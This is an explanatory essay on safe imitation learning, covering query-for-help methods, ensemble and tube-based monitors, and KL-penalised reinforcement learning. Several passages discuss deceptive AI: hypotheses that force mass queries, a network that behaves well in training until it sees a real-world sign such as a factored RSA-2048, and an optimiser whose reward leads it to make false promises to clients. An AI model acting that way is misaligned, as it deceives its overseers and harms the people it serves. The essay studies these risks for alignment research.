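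In the licence example, such a hypothesis might set the probability of sending a licence at 0.99 or more for countries the representative has already dealt with, and anywhere from 0 to 1 for all others. If the minimum rule used the lowest value, the imitator would ask about every new country. It would also ask many unnecessary questions, and somebody would still have to realise that the hypothesis should leave the probability open for new countries. Paul Christiano was fairly uncertain that the approach would work, and Kosoy described her ideas for a practical algorithm as nowhere near a solution.

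### A world that treats the imitator differently

Now suppose the record omits the client's country because the representative learns it by telephone. In the record, she appears to decline one request in a thousand at random, and a candidate on the list predicts exactly that. The imitator can match her refusal rate and still refuse the wrong clients. About one in a thousand of the licences it sends go to a sanctioned country, while none of hers do. The same recorded action therefore has different consequences depending on who chose it, which violates fairness.

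The formal definition uses the query record, in which qₖ is 1 if the demonstrator chose the action at step k and 0 if the imitator did.

- The world is fair if the probabilities of the observation at step t, given the actions and observations so far, do not depend on any of q₁, …, qₜ.
- The demonstrator is fair if the probabilities of her action at step t do not depend on any of q₁, …, qₜ₋₁.

The two theorems about whole histories assume that the world does not discriminate between the imitator and the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues argue that events cannot unfold similarly if it does. For example, a client might leave after recognising that a machine wrote an email, however well it was written. The theorems on query frequency, on keeping the true policy plausible and on convergence don't need this assumption.

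One objection is that the user acting and the machine acting are always physically different events. The representative spends minutes typing a reply, while the program sends the same words from a server in a fraction of a second. The mathematics treats these as the same action, so strictly speaking no real deployment is fair. If the difference is harmful, queries cannot reveal it, because the person acts at every query.

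In practice, the physical difference matters only if it affects what happens later, but small effects can compound. If each response of the world is up to 0.1 per cent more likely when the imitator takes an action than when the demonstrator takes the same action, a history of 1,000 steps can become about 2.7 times as likely. At 1 per cent per step, the factor is about 21,000. If a response can happen to the imitator but never to the demonstrator, the factor has no upper limit.

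The company can remove some of the differences by sending all replies from the same address after a similar delay. If it wants to tell clients that software may have written a reply, it can put that notice on the representative's emails too. Clients then can't tell from the notice who wrote a particular email, though the comparison is now with a representative whose emails all carry the notice.

The demonstrator's own fairness is harder to ensure. If the imitator has written the last 40 emails to a client, the demonstrator may not have read them when it asks her to write the next one. Her email would then differ from the one she'd have written after writing the other 40 herself. The company could require her to read all the earlier emails first, but that would make every query slower.

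### Waiting for an answer

In the formal setting, a query takes one step, and the environment does not change until the demonstrator has chosen an action. An email assistant can come close to this, since a client who waits an hour for an answer about a discount usually loses little. A car at speed can't, because it keeps moving while the driver responds. If the driver needs five seconds to look up and take the wheel, a car going 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in that time. The imitator has to steer until the driver takes over, even though it queried the driver because its plausible policies disagreed on what to do.

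The car could ask the demonstrator earlier, by predicting where the policies will disagree five seconds from now, but this requires a model of the road, which the method doesn't otherwise need. The car could also brake while it waits for an answer. It would then brake more often than the minimum rule allows, and perhaps in places where the demonstrator never would, such as a tunnel. The designers would need a separate reason to believe braking there is safe.

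Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study what a learner can do when no human supervisor is available but it always has a safe fallback. They chose this case partly because assigning a human supervisor to every deployed system may become impractical. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It is positive in a fully familiar situation and changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that situation.

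Their first theorem shows that a learner that always acts in the first round, whatever the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. This happens if the reward falls steadily with distance and situations can be so unfamiliar that their average distance is infinite. Their second theorem shows that being able to abstain does not always prevent large losses. Suppose there are T rounds, and every situation lies at distance T. The policy might earn 1 everywhere, or only 1 − LT at that distance. Trying it once loses about LT if it is bad, and never trying it forfeits T if it is good. Whatever the learner does, its loss in one of these two cases grows in proportion to T. Abstaining does not reveal which case holds, whereas a demonstrator's answers could at least provide guidance.

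Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm whose average loss per round shrinks to zero when situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution. The algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations. But it needs a safe fallback, which a car on a motorway may not have.

Other work treats handing over control as a skill to learn. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of test environments in which an agent must decide when to yield control to a costly expert. The agent trains without experts, so at test time it must adapt to their interventions as well as to changes in the environment.

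A demonstrator who can answer queries from one imitator may be unable to answer queries from thousands. Suppose 10,000 email assistants each make one decision a minute and ask for help with one decision in a thousand. They send about ten queries a minute, and 20 people can keep up if each answers one a minute. If a new kind of request then reaches every assistant at once and they all ask for help, the same 20 people need more than eight hours to answer the 10,000 queries.

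In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked whether waiting is safe, or whether all the aligned systems might block at the same time. If they did, less cautious systems could keep acting while the aligned ones waited. Kosoy had assumed in analyzing her own query rule that asking never makes a safe course of action unsafe, and she acknowledged that this assumption should be questioned.

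Deceptive hypotheses increase the risk that many imitators will stop to query their demonstrators at once, because any such hypothesis can force a query at a chosen moment. If thousands of imitators share the same candidate hypotheses, a single deceptive one could stop them all together. Larger teams of demonstrators would help, as would giving different systems different candidates, but neither would help much if an unexpected event triggered the queries and also cut off communication with the demonstrators.

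### What the demonstrator does when asked

The theorems compare the imitator with the demonstrator, so a successful imitator reproduces her faults as well as her strengths. If she loses one client in twenty, an imitator that also loses one in twenty is working as intended. Whether a system can safely outperform its demonstrator is a separate problem.

Her overall record can also be misleading, because the imitator asks mostly about unusual cases. Suppose she makes 100 serious mistakes in 100,000 emails, and 50 of them are in the 1,000 most unusual emails. Her overall error rate is one in a thousand, but if the imitator handles all the ordinary emails and she answers only the unusual ones, her error rate will be one in twenty. The company is no worse off in total, provided she stays as good as before. If she gets out of practice because the imitator does the routine work, her policy depends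 on who has been acting, which again violates fairness.

The minimum rule offers some protection. In a fair world, as long as the true policy stays in the plausible set, the imitator hands the demonstrator only situations she could have reached by herself, though she might have reached a given one only once in a million correspondences.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* also measures its learner against the demonstrator, whom it calls a mentor. Regret here is the demonstrator's probability of getting through all T steps without an irreparable error, minus the learner's. If the demonstrator would cause a catastrophe half the time, so would a learner with zero regret. The paper therefore recommends a demonstrator who is almost always safe, and suggests that if no such person exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

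### Similarity in place of a prior

The same paper avoids Bayesian inference because it needs a prior that includes the truth and a posterior that a computer can calculate. It relies instead on local generalization, the assumption that what the demonstrator does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in situation s, and π*(s) is the demonstrator's action there, then for any two situations s and s′,

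|μ(s, π*(s)) − μ(s, π*(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

This assumption is not enough by itself. The paper proves that any learner whose queries become rare will almost certainly cause a catastrophe on some problems, even though the demonstrator never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner identify it in the next.

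For instance, with 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. With 1,000 queries, the learner leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and has to guess there. If half of its guesses are wrong, its chance of getting through all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

Learning becomes possible if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. The learner assigns a weight to each policy in the class and occasionally queries the demonstrator at random to update the weights, which keeps its mistakes few. It also queries the demonstrator whenever its intended action is one the demonstrator has not chosen, in an earlier query, in a sufficiently similar situation. This keeps the harm from each remaining mistake small.

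Plaut and colleagues extend the approach to worlds where actions have permanent effects. Their bound on queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Their bound on the added risk of catastrophe shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The earlier paper's bound on risk shrinks slightly faster, but its bound on queries also grows faster. The table shows the newer rates without constants or logarithmic factors.

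| Dimensions n | Queries in a million steps | Steps before the risk factor falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 934,000 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

At these rates, a learner in ten dimensions asks for help on more than about half of the first million steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than linear when the dimension n is large, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that an initial set of demonstrations could improve the bounds significantly.

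Both papers still assume realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's policy is in the known class. They also assume that this policy is deterministic, which Cohen and colleagues do not. In return, the class can be uncountable, and the designers don't have to estimate the prior weight of the true policy.

The distance check can also catch a cue that no policy in the class uses. If the distance measure places sanctioned countries far from the others, the learner asks about a sanctioned client before sending a licence. It keeps asking in later cases, because all the licences the demonstrator has approved went to clients far from the sanctioned ones. But if the measure doesn't take country into account, the check can't distinguish a sanctioned client from an ordinary one, and it fails in the same way as the candidate policies.

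Plaut and colleagues illustrate the choice of measure with spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot are normally similar, but if the risk of cancer rose abruptly above 3 mm, a good description would have to distinguish them. The learner needs only the distance to the nearest relevant case, not the full description. Their proof still requires it to calculate that distance perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has built such a detector, and in CoinRun, a detector working from the raw screen image barely improved on the agent's own uncertainty, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels.

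Plaut and colleagues also describe a 2019 result by Kosoy that requires less skill from the demonstrator. In worlds with finitely many states, a learner can eventually achieve optimal reward with a mediocre demonstrator, provided she takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

### Checks before deployment

Designers can measure how quickly the demonstrator answers. Testing whether she acts safely is harder, because serious errors are rare. If she makes none in 3,000 rehearsed handovers, designers can be 95 per cent confident only that her rate of serious errors is below about one in a thousand. Realizability, the condition that one of the candidate policies matches hers exactly, is the hardest to establish, because no test can confirm an exact match, even though tests can rule out every candidate.

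| Condition | Possible check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The true policy is among the candidates | Compare predictions with her answers, sorted by every cue that anyone suspects | Whether she uses a cue that nobody suspects |
| The world treats both alike | Send some of her own replies, chosen at random, through the imitator's channel | Rare reactions, and information she gets outside the record |
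| She acts the same whoever acted before | Give her matching correspondences, some of which she did not write | Whether she loses skill over months of rare use |
| She can answer in time | Hold unannounced drills, including some in which every system asks at once | Whether an emergency would also cut her off |
| Waiting does no harm | Work out the worst result of the longest likely delay | Situations that nobody listed |
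| Her own choices are safe | Rehearse unusual cases as well as ordinary ones | Failures too rare to appear in rehearsal |

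## Approximating the plausible set with neural networks

All of these checks assume the imitator can apply the minimum rule, but no computer can apply it exactly outside small examples. The travel agency's half a million candidates were manageable because each was a list of twelve independent probabilities. An imitator that drives from camera images needs candidates that turn pixels into steering. In practice, these are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Even a network with only a thousand parameters, each limited to two values, would give about 10³⁰¹ candidates to rank.

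Engineers use signals that require less computation to detect when an imitator is in a situation it hasn't learned to handle. Much of this work is older than the minimum rule and comes from robotics, where the aim was to let an imitator gather training data without damaging the robot. Cohen and colleagues note that all the experiments they review use environments that restart.

### Predicting the imitator's error

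The simplest substitute keeps a single candidate policy and adds a second network that predicts when the first will go wrong. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call their version SafeDAgger. It works as follows:

1. Clone the demonstrator from recorded drives.
2. Label each recorded image "safe" if the clone's steering is close enough to the demonstrator's, and "unsafe" otherwise.
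3. Train the second network to predict this label from the image alone.
4. Let the clone drive while the prediction is "safe", and give the demonstrator the wheel while it is "unsafe".
5. Add the images predicted to be unsafe to the data, with the demonstrator's steering, then retrain both networks and repeat from step 4.

Zhang and Cho tested this in a car racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. Their demonstrator was a program that could read the positions and speeds of the other cars directly. Steering ran from −1 to 1, and the clone counted as safe if its steering was within 0.05 of the demonstrator's, which was the case for about 78 per cent of the training images. A clone from step 1 drove poorly by itself. Zhang and Cho report that the same clone drove perfectly with the second network deciding when to hand over to the demonstrator, which drove 7.11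 per cent of the time on empty roads and 10.81 per cent in traffic. After three more rounds of training, the clone drove perfectly without help. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of training examples, drawn at random from as many as 390,000 per round.

SafeDAgger loses the guarantee about actions the demonstrator would never take, because it has no plausible set to rule them out. Whenever the second network wrongly predicts "safe", the clone takes whatever action it had chosen. No theorem bounds how often that happens, and lowering a threshold such as α does not correct the predictor's errors.

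The predictor may also share the clone's blind spots. Its input is the clone's internal summary of the image, taken from one of the later layers, so it cannot react to anything the summary leaves out. Trinh and colleagues suspected that the coin in CoinRun had been left out in this way. Zhang and Cho had reasons for optimism, since they trained the predictor partly on separate data and its task is easier than the clone's. It might only need to tell a crowded road from an empty one. Judging by their sample images, it reacted mainly to other cars and sharp bends, which is a reasonable rule of thumb on a race track but offers little protection against a hazard that never appeared in training.

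Zhang and Cho also trained a model to predict one second ahead, because a person can't take the wheel instantly as a program can. The results were similar, but one second of warning would still be too little for a driver who needs five seconds to look up.

LazyDAgger (Hoque et al., 2021), a version with two error levels, also adds random noise to the demonstrator's actions during training, so that the recordings include recoveries from small errors (Lemmel, Kranzl et al., *TubeDAgger*, 2025). This makes sense for a simulated robot, but adding noise to a sales representative's emails would be a poor way to protect her clients, and it would change the behaviour that the imitator is supposed to match.

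### Random variation within one network

A second family of substitutes is meant to approximate a posterior. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. If an engineer leaves it on after training, the network produces a slightly different action each time it processes the same image. In *DropoutDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) treat these varying actions as samples from a Bayesian posterior and use them to estimate whether the imitator's action is safe compared with the demonstrator's. They report better performance and safety than other variants of DAgger on a simple driving task and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

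All the variations come from one set of parameters, though, so anything that training got wrong in those parameters can affect every sample.

A variational posterior is a more explicit approximation. The engineer chooses a family of distributions over the parameters that is easy to compute with, such as an independent bell curve for each parameter, and usually adjusts it to minimise the KL divergence from the approximation to the true posterior. In that direction, the divergence heavily penalises including networks that the true posterior rules out, but only lightly penalises omitting networks that it allows. If the approximation matches the true posterior except that it leaves out a group of networks with 1 per cent of the weight, the divergence is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. Leaving out half of the weight raises it to only ln 2, or about 0.69. An approximation can score well and still omit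 the one group that contains the true policy, and the score doesn't depend on how harmful the remaining networks are. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy suggested using mixtures of several simpler distributions, which could cover more than one such group.

Drawing samples from the posterior, as in query by committee, would not be enough even if the posterior were perfect, because a small sample can easily leave out the true policy. If that policy has a posterior weight of 10⁻⁴, the imitator needs about 46,000 draws for a 99 per cent chance of including it.

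### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting values. Their predictions should agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere, so their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) chose ensembles over dropout after a small test. They fitted a wavy curve to eight points and compared each method's uncertainty with that of a Gaussian process, a standard technique that computes a posterior over curves. The ensembles looked most like the Gaussian process, and the simplest ensemble needed 300 passes through the data, while dropout used 2,400. They compared the results by eye, on one curve without noise.

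In EnsembleDAgger, the imitator proposes the average of the networks' actions, and it may act during training only if two conditions hold:

- the squared distance between its action and the demonstrator's is at most τ (the discrepancy rule);
- the variance among the networks' actions is at most χ (the doubt rule).

Checking the first condition requires the demonstrator's answer, so only the doubt rule could tell an imitator at work when to ask for one.

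Menda and colleagues compared the two rules on an ensemble of ten networks learning to balance a pendulum. They adjusted τ and χ so that each rule let the imitator act in the same share of all possible states. With the doubt rule, the permitted states clustered around those in the training data. The discrepancy rule permitted scattered states, including some in dangerous regions where the imitator agreed with the demonstrator by chance.

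On HalfCheetah, with five networks and seven rounds of training, the doubt rule also produced a better imitator for the same drop in the score the imitator and demonstrator earned together. Using both rules was always at least as cautious as using either alone. Menda and colleagues had no strict definition of failure in this task, so they used a high score as a proxy for safety. They did not report how often the demonstrator intervened.

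They also acknowledge that the method equates unfamiliarity with danger. This assumption fails if the demonstrator must often pass close to danger to do the task, since the imitator then becomes familiar with states where a small error is fatal. They give no method for choosing τ and χ.

Several parts of the original guarantee do not hold for an ensemble. A handful of networks almost certainly does not include the demonstrator's true policy. The networks also have no posterior weights, so there is no equivalent of α/w, the upper limit on the probability of dropping the true policy from the plausible set. The proof of that limit also assumes that a candidate policy stays fixed, so it does not apply if engineers retrain all the networks after each batch of answers.

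### Averaging and taking the minimum

EnsembleDAgger also uses disagreement differently from the minimum rule. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which builds on EnsembleDAgger, writes EnsembleDAgger's rule as an average action with a limit on its standard deviation. Both the average and the standard deviation dilute the influence of a minority of ensemble members.

Suppose an ensemble decides whether to send a trial licence to a client in a sanctioned country. One network has learned the demonstrator's rule and gives "send" a probability of zero. The others all give it 0.99.

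| Networks in the ensemble | Average | Standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 0.099 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.031 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.1 on the standard deviation, the imitator asks for help if it has ten networks but sends the licence if it has a hundred, because a lone correct network raises the standard deviation less in a larger ensemble. Under the minimum rule, a larger ensemble can only make the imitator more cautious, because an extra network can lower the minimum but never raise it.

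A badly trained network can block an action just as a good one can, so with enough networks the imitator might never act. The exact rule deals with this through its posterior weights. Engineers could do the same with an ensemble by freezing the networks after training and giving each one a weight that changes with the demonstrator's answers. The theorems would then apply if one of the frozen networks matched the demonstrator exactly, but in practice none would.

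Continuous actions make the minimum harder to use. Menda and colleagues trained each network to output a single action, and two networks almost never output exactly the same steering angle. The minimum probability of every angle would then be zero, and the imitator would always ask. To use the minimum rule, each network must output a distribution instead. If two networks predict bell curves centred on 0.10 and 0.14, both with a standard deviation of 0.05, the curves overlap by about 69 per cent, so the imitator would ask about 31 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation were 0.01, it would ask about 95 per cent of the time.

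Single outputs are also risky when the demonstrator acts differently in the same situation. Suppose the demonstrator passes a tree in the road on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average, which is to drive into the tree. Every network in the ensemble can learn this, so the variance is low and the doubt rule lets the imitator continue. Menda and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the demonstrator mostly has one preferred action. Candidates that output distributions could represent both choices. If they agreed on the odds, the imitator would use the minimum rule to pick a side without asking the demonstrator.

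When an imitator writes text, how often it interrupts the demonstrator depends heavily on what counts as an action. If it writes emails word by word and has a 1 per cent chance of asking the demonstrator about each word, it will interrupt at least once in about 87 per cent of 200-word emails.

### Staying close to familiar states

Some recent methods, such as TubeDAgger by Lemmel and colleagues, don't measure disagreement. TubeDAgger uses recorded runs of the demonstrator to compute a tube, which gives the region where the demonstrator's state should lie at each moment of a task, with a chosen confidence. The imitator keeps control while it stays well inside the tube. When it strays past an outer limit, the demonstrator takes over until the state is back within an inner limit. This doesn't require training an error predictor, and the imitator can act differently from the demonstrator as long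 as it ends up in similar states.

Lemmel and colleagues compared the three methods on simulated robots. They counted how often control switched between the demonstrator and the imitator before the imitator could do the task alone. The counts in the main text differ considerably from those in the appendix, so the table gives both, with the main text's first.

| Task | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | TubeDAgger |
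|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 242 / 172 | 220 / 235 | 187 / 10 |
| HalfCheetah | 536 / 316 | 109 / 66 | 84 / 31 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 2,327 / 118 | 0 / 188 | 0 / 0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,426 / 94 | 284 / 155 | 32 / 0 |

TubeDAgger has the lowest count in both versions, sometimes tied, but it is hard to say by how much. Its final score on HalfCheetah was about 10 per cent below LazyDAgger's and 15 per cent below EnsembleDAgger's, although the ensemble had five times as many parameters. These results do not quite support Lemmel and colleagues' claim that TubeDAgger kept the same reward. Their claim that it is less sensitive to the choice of thresholds holds for the inverted pendulum, where LazyDAgger's score fell from 1,000 to about 24 at its loosest setting, while TubeDAgger's stayed at 1,000 for three settings out of four. On HalfCheetah, however, TubeDAgger's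 scores varied more than LazyDAgger's.

A tube can only trigger a response after an action has taken the robot to an unusual state. This is acceptable for a robot that can regain its balance, but it would not stop a sales imitator from promising a feature the software lacks, because the correspondence looks normal until the email is sent. TubeDAgger also needs a measure of the robot's progress through the task, so that it can compare the current state with the right part of the tube.

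Two 2026 papers from the University of New Hampshire replace the demonstrator with an automatic correction. In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) study robot arms that work from camera images. They map the region in which the goal is visible and looks familiar to the policy's vision system, and a recovery controller steers the arm back whenever it is about to leave it. In a simulated lifting task, this raised one policy's success rate from about 92 per cent to 100 per cent. The rate rose from about 50 to 79 per cent when a similar-looking object was added as a distraction, and from about 59 to 86 per cent on a real arm without distractions.

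Ahmed and colleagues aim for what they call an "execution guarantee". They define it as the policy achieving its best attainable success rate, so the guarantee can hold while the real arm still fails about one attempt in seven.

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, add a third criterion, whether the gripper is in a good position to grasp the object. A network combines the criteria into a safety score h, which is positive when the task still looks achievable. A second function, Q, estimates the lowest score that the arm will meet if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π:

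Q(s, a) = min{ h(s, a), γ Q(s′, π(s′)) }.

Here s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor for later steps. If the scores over four steps are 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, then without discounting Q is negative because the lowest score is negative, even though the sum is positive. The monitor then intervenes by changing the action in the direction that raises Q fastest.

TAIL-Safe takes this minimum over future moments for a single policy, whereas Cohen and colleagues take theirs over several policies at a single moment. TAIL-Safe can therefore predict a failed grasp several steps ahead, but it has no other policies with which to check whether the demonstrator would have reached for that object.

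Learning where a policy fails requires examples of failure. Ahmed and Begum collect these in a simulator built from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran about 500 attempts per task with deliberate disturbances, and about 40 per cent failed. They report that, on the real arm, policies that fail under disturbances succeeded consistently with TAIL-Safe's help. They describe the assurance as empirical and limit it to objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their expected positions. Nobody can build a similar simulator of a company's clients that quickly, so a sales imitator would still have to ask a person.

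### Gradient descent and Bayesian updating

All of these substitutes rely on networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that most reduces its error. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who helped introduce the term "inner alignment", raised this reliance as the main objection to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. His first comment said the paper assumed the problem away by treating the imitator as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah agreed that the work mostly leaves out what makes inner alignment hard in practice, but replied that it does something like solving the problem for a search that selects models by Bayesian updating. Hubinger then withdrew the comment, saying he had misread the setup, and became more enthusiastic about the paper.

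Hubinger still had a narrower objection. Gradient descent finds one network, which in Bayesian terms resembles the most probable candidate under a prior that favours simplicity. The minimum rule requires several of the most probable candidates, and Hubinger thought it would be very difficult to get those from a local search, which only finds the easiest model that behaves well. If that model is deceptive, it doesn't help that an honest one exists elsewhere in the space of possible networks.

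Cohen doubted that such a narrow search could lead to general intelligence. People do science by comparing many hypotheses, and he expected any search that could produce a general predictor to consider every model a person could think of. Hubinger answered that gradient descent doesn't have to do science itself as long as it can find an agent that does. Cohen then suggested that a trained network might compare several models of the world internally each time it acts. Even if he is right, engineers couldn't take a minimum over those models because they would have no list of them.

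Kosoy was more hopeful about carrying the method over to neural networks. She suggested that if gradient descent finds the most probable candidate, repeating it from random starting points or adding noise might find roughly the top few. She also proposed evolving a population of networks and checking how well they agree, or measuring confidence with a Gaussian process derived from the network's architecture. She conceded that none of these approaches would have formal guarantees, but saw this as a general problem with deep learning that other researchers were already working on.

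Hubinger replied that networks trained by the same process behave alike. He pointed to evidence that large networks have low variance, meaning that repeating the training gives much the same result, and that the variance probably keeps falling as networks grow. Low variance is usually desirable, but it means that agreement within an ensemble doesn't show whether the networks are all correct or have all made the same mistake.

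Suppose each of five networks has a 20 per cent chance of missing the sanctions rule. If they miss it independently, all five do so about once in 3,000 cases. Now suppose that half of each network's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a cue that this kind of network rarely learns. All five then miss the rule in about 10 per cent of cases. Adding more networks would barely lower that figure, because the first few already remove most of the independent errors and more networks don't remove the shared ones.

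The experiments with EnsembleDAgger show that the networks disagree more in states far from the training data, which is encouraging. But they don't show how large the shared part is. The pendulum's state is just an angle and a speed, so there was no hidden cue for all the networks to miss.

Another commenter shared this worry about ensembles. He suspected that the networks might make the same odd errors because they share a prior and pick up the same misleading patterns in the data, but he still felt safer with an ensemble than with a single model. Cohen agreed that the errors may be correlated, and said he claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning. Elsewhere in the discussion, he observed that his method depends on error bounds, which neural networks lack. He thought that learning algorithms with proper bounds might be safer building blocks, and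 gave the example of gated linear networks, which learn without backpropagation.

One of Kosoy's ideas addresses correlated errors more directly. For each prediction, engineers could train a second network to make the opposite prediction, then compare how long the two took to train or how large their parameters became. In the licence example, the second network would have to fit all the past data and also output a refusal for this client. If it could do so almost as easily as the first, the data would not be enough to determine the right answer, and the imitator should ask. This method searches deliberately for a plausible network that disagrees, rather than relying on a random restart to produce one, but it requires training another network for every decision.

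She also proposed training a single network to know when to ask. The training would use artificial environments in which the true probabilities qᵢ of all outcomes are known. The network would earn nothing for asking, and for predicting probabilities pᵢ it would earn

1 − (1 − δ) × max (pᵢ + ε)/(qᵢ + ε),

where the maximum is over all outcomes i, and δ and ε are small positive numbers. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. Giving a probability of 0.01 to something that never happens earns about −8.9. Like the minimum rule, this reward makes it very costly to overestimate the chance of an action the demonstrator would not take. Kosoy thought this version was probably not quite right but that something similar might work.

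Hubinger objected that a network trained on a reward might not pursue that reward. A deceptive network could predict well throughout training and wait for a sign that it was in the real world, such as news that someone had factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Trainers can't fake that sign without factoring the number themselves. Kosoy replied that if the real world is another draw from the distribution that produced the artificial environments, no such sign exists. Hubinger thought that any system able to compete in the real world could distinguish it from training. He eventually accepted that, on her definition, the difficulty lies in realizability, but he seriously questioned whether anyone could rely on that assumption in practice.

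## Limiting an optimising agent to what the demonstrator might do

Even a perfect implementation of the minimum rule would do no better than its demonstrator. If another method produces a sales agent that wins more contracts, companies have a strong incentive to use it, however safe the imitator is. Developers who want better performance can give the imitator a stronger demonstrator or train it further to earn a reward.

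### Amplified demonstrators

The sales representative could handle harder cases if she had a few imitators of herself as assistants. A new imitator could then learn to act like the whole team, copies of that imitator could become the assistants in a more capable team, and so on. Alignment researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

Errors from each round carry over into the next. Suppose, optimistically, that an imitator never makes any event more than k times as likely as its own demonstrator does, and that each team has four assistants. Compared with a team made up entirely of people, the first imitator stays within a factor of k. A team with four copies of that imitator can reach a factor of k⁴, an imitator of that team can reach k⁵, and another round raises the limit to k²¹. If k is 1.01, the limit after three rounds is still only about 1.23. If k is 148, which is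 the factor when the query probabilities sum to at most 5, the limit is already about 7 × 10¹⁰ after two rounds.

The chance of losing the true policy grows more slowly, because it only adds from round to round. If it is 1 per cent per round, it is at most 3 per cent after three rounds. As long as the true policy is not lost, the imitators never do anything the all-human team would never do. But each team is more complex than the last, so it becomes harder to ensure that its true policy is among the candidates. A large team of imitated people may also behave badly even if every imitation is accurate.

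### Penalising departures from a base policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that earn a high reward. The reward is a measurable substitute for what the developers want. For an agent that sells software, the reward might be the number of clients who sign, which the agent could raise by promising features the software lacks.

A common precaution is to penalise the agent for departing from a base policy that the developers consider acceptable. The agent then maximises

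expected reward − λ × KL(agent ‖ base policy),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers can also set a fixed budget for the KL divergence. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and an agent pays b nats to make certain an action that has probability e^(−b) under the base policy. The divergence is infinite if the agent ever does something that the base policy never does.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that all cutting-edge language models were agents of this kind. The base policy is a model trained to predict text, much of it written by people, so it only approximates the people whose behaviour the developers trust.

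In the earlier example of a client who asks for a discount, after the representative had declined once, the Bayes mixture assigned probability 2/3 to declining again, 3/10 to granting the discount and 1/30 to making a false promise. Suppose the reward is 0 for declining, 0.5 for the discount and 1 for the false promise, and λ is 0.2. For a single decision, the best policy multiplies each base probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one.

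| Base policy | Agent declines | Agent grants discount | Agent makes false promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The representative's own policy, if she is Firm | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Bayes mixture | 7% | 39% | 53% |

An optimiser that stays close to the mixture makes the false promise more than half the time, although a Firm representative never would.

Cohen and colleagues prove in two lines that closeness to the base policy guarantees nothing about closeness to the demonstrator. Take any ε between 0 and 1. The demonstrator never makes the promise, while the base policy and the agent both make it with probability ε/2. Then

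- the divergence from the agent to the base policy is 0;
- the divergence from the demonstrator to the base policy is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε;
- the divergence from the agent to the demonstrator is infinite.

Training an imitator makes the divergence from demonstrator to base policy small, and the penalty does the same for the divergence from agent to base policy. Even if both divergences are almost zero, the agent can do things the demonstrator would never do.

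### How an optimiser can exploit the base policy

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that more demonstrations would solve the problem by bringing the base policy closer to the demonstrator. Their base policy is a Bayes mixture over all computable policies, with prior weights that halve with every extra bit of program length. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly.

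The theorem concerns unprecedented events, such as the first email from Iceland or the arrival of email number 1,048,576. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognises x. Let U be the agent's utility function, for instance its total reward, and let v be any target below the highest expected utility it could reach. When an unprecedented event E happens, there is a policy that achieves more than v and whose divergence from the base policy, over the rest of the agent's life, is less than

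K(U) + K(E) + K(vp) + d bits.

Here p is the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that plans and updates beliefs. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any candidate policy and write a second program that runs it until E happens. From then on, the second program searches for a policy that achieves more than v and follows it. The search uses the number vp to recognise when it has found one.
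2. The extra instructions take Δ bits, where Δ is the sum above. The second program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the first one's weight.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of training changes the ratio of their weights.
4. The same holds for every candidate, so the programs that switch hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E happens.
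5. The mixture therefore gives any series of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is never more than Δ bits, so its average, the KL divergence, can't be either.

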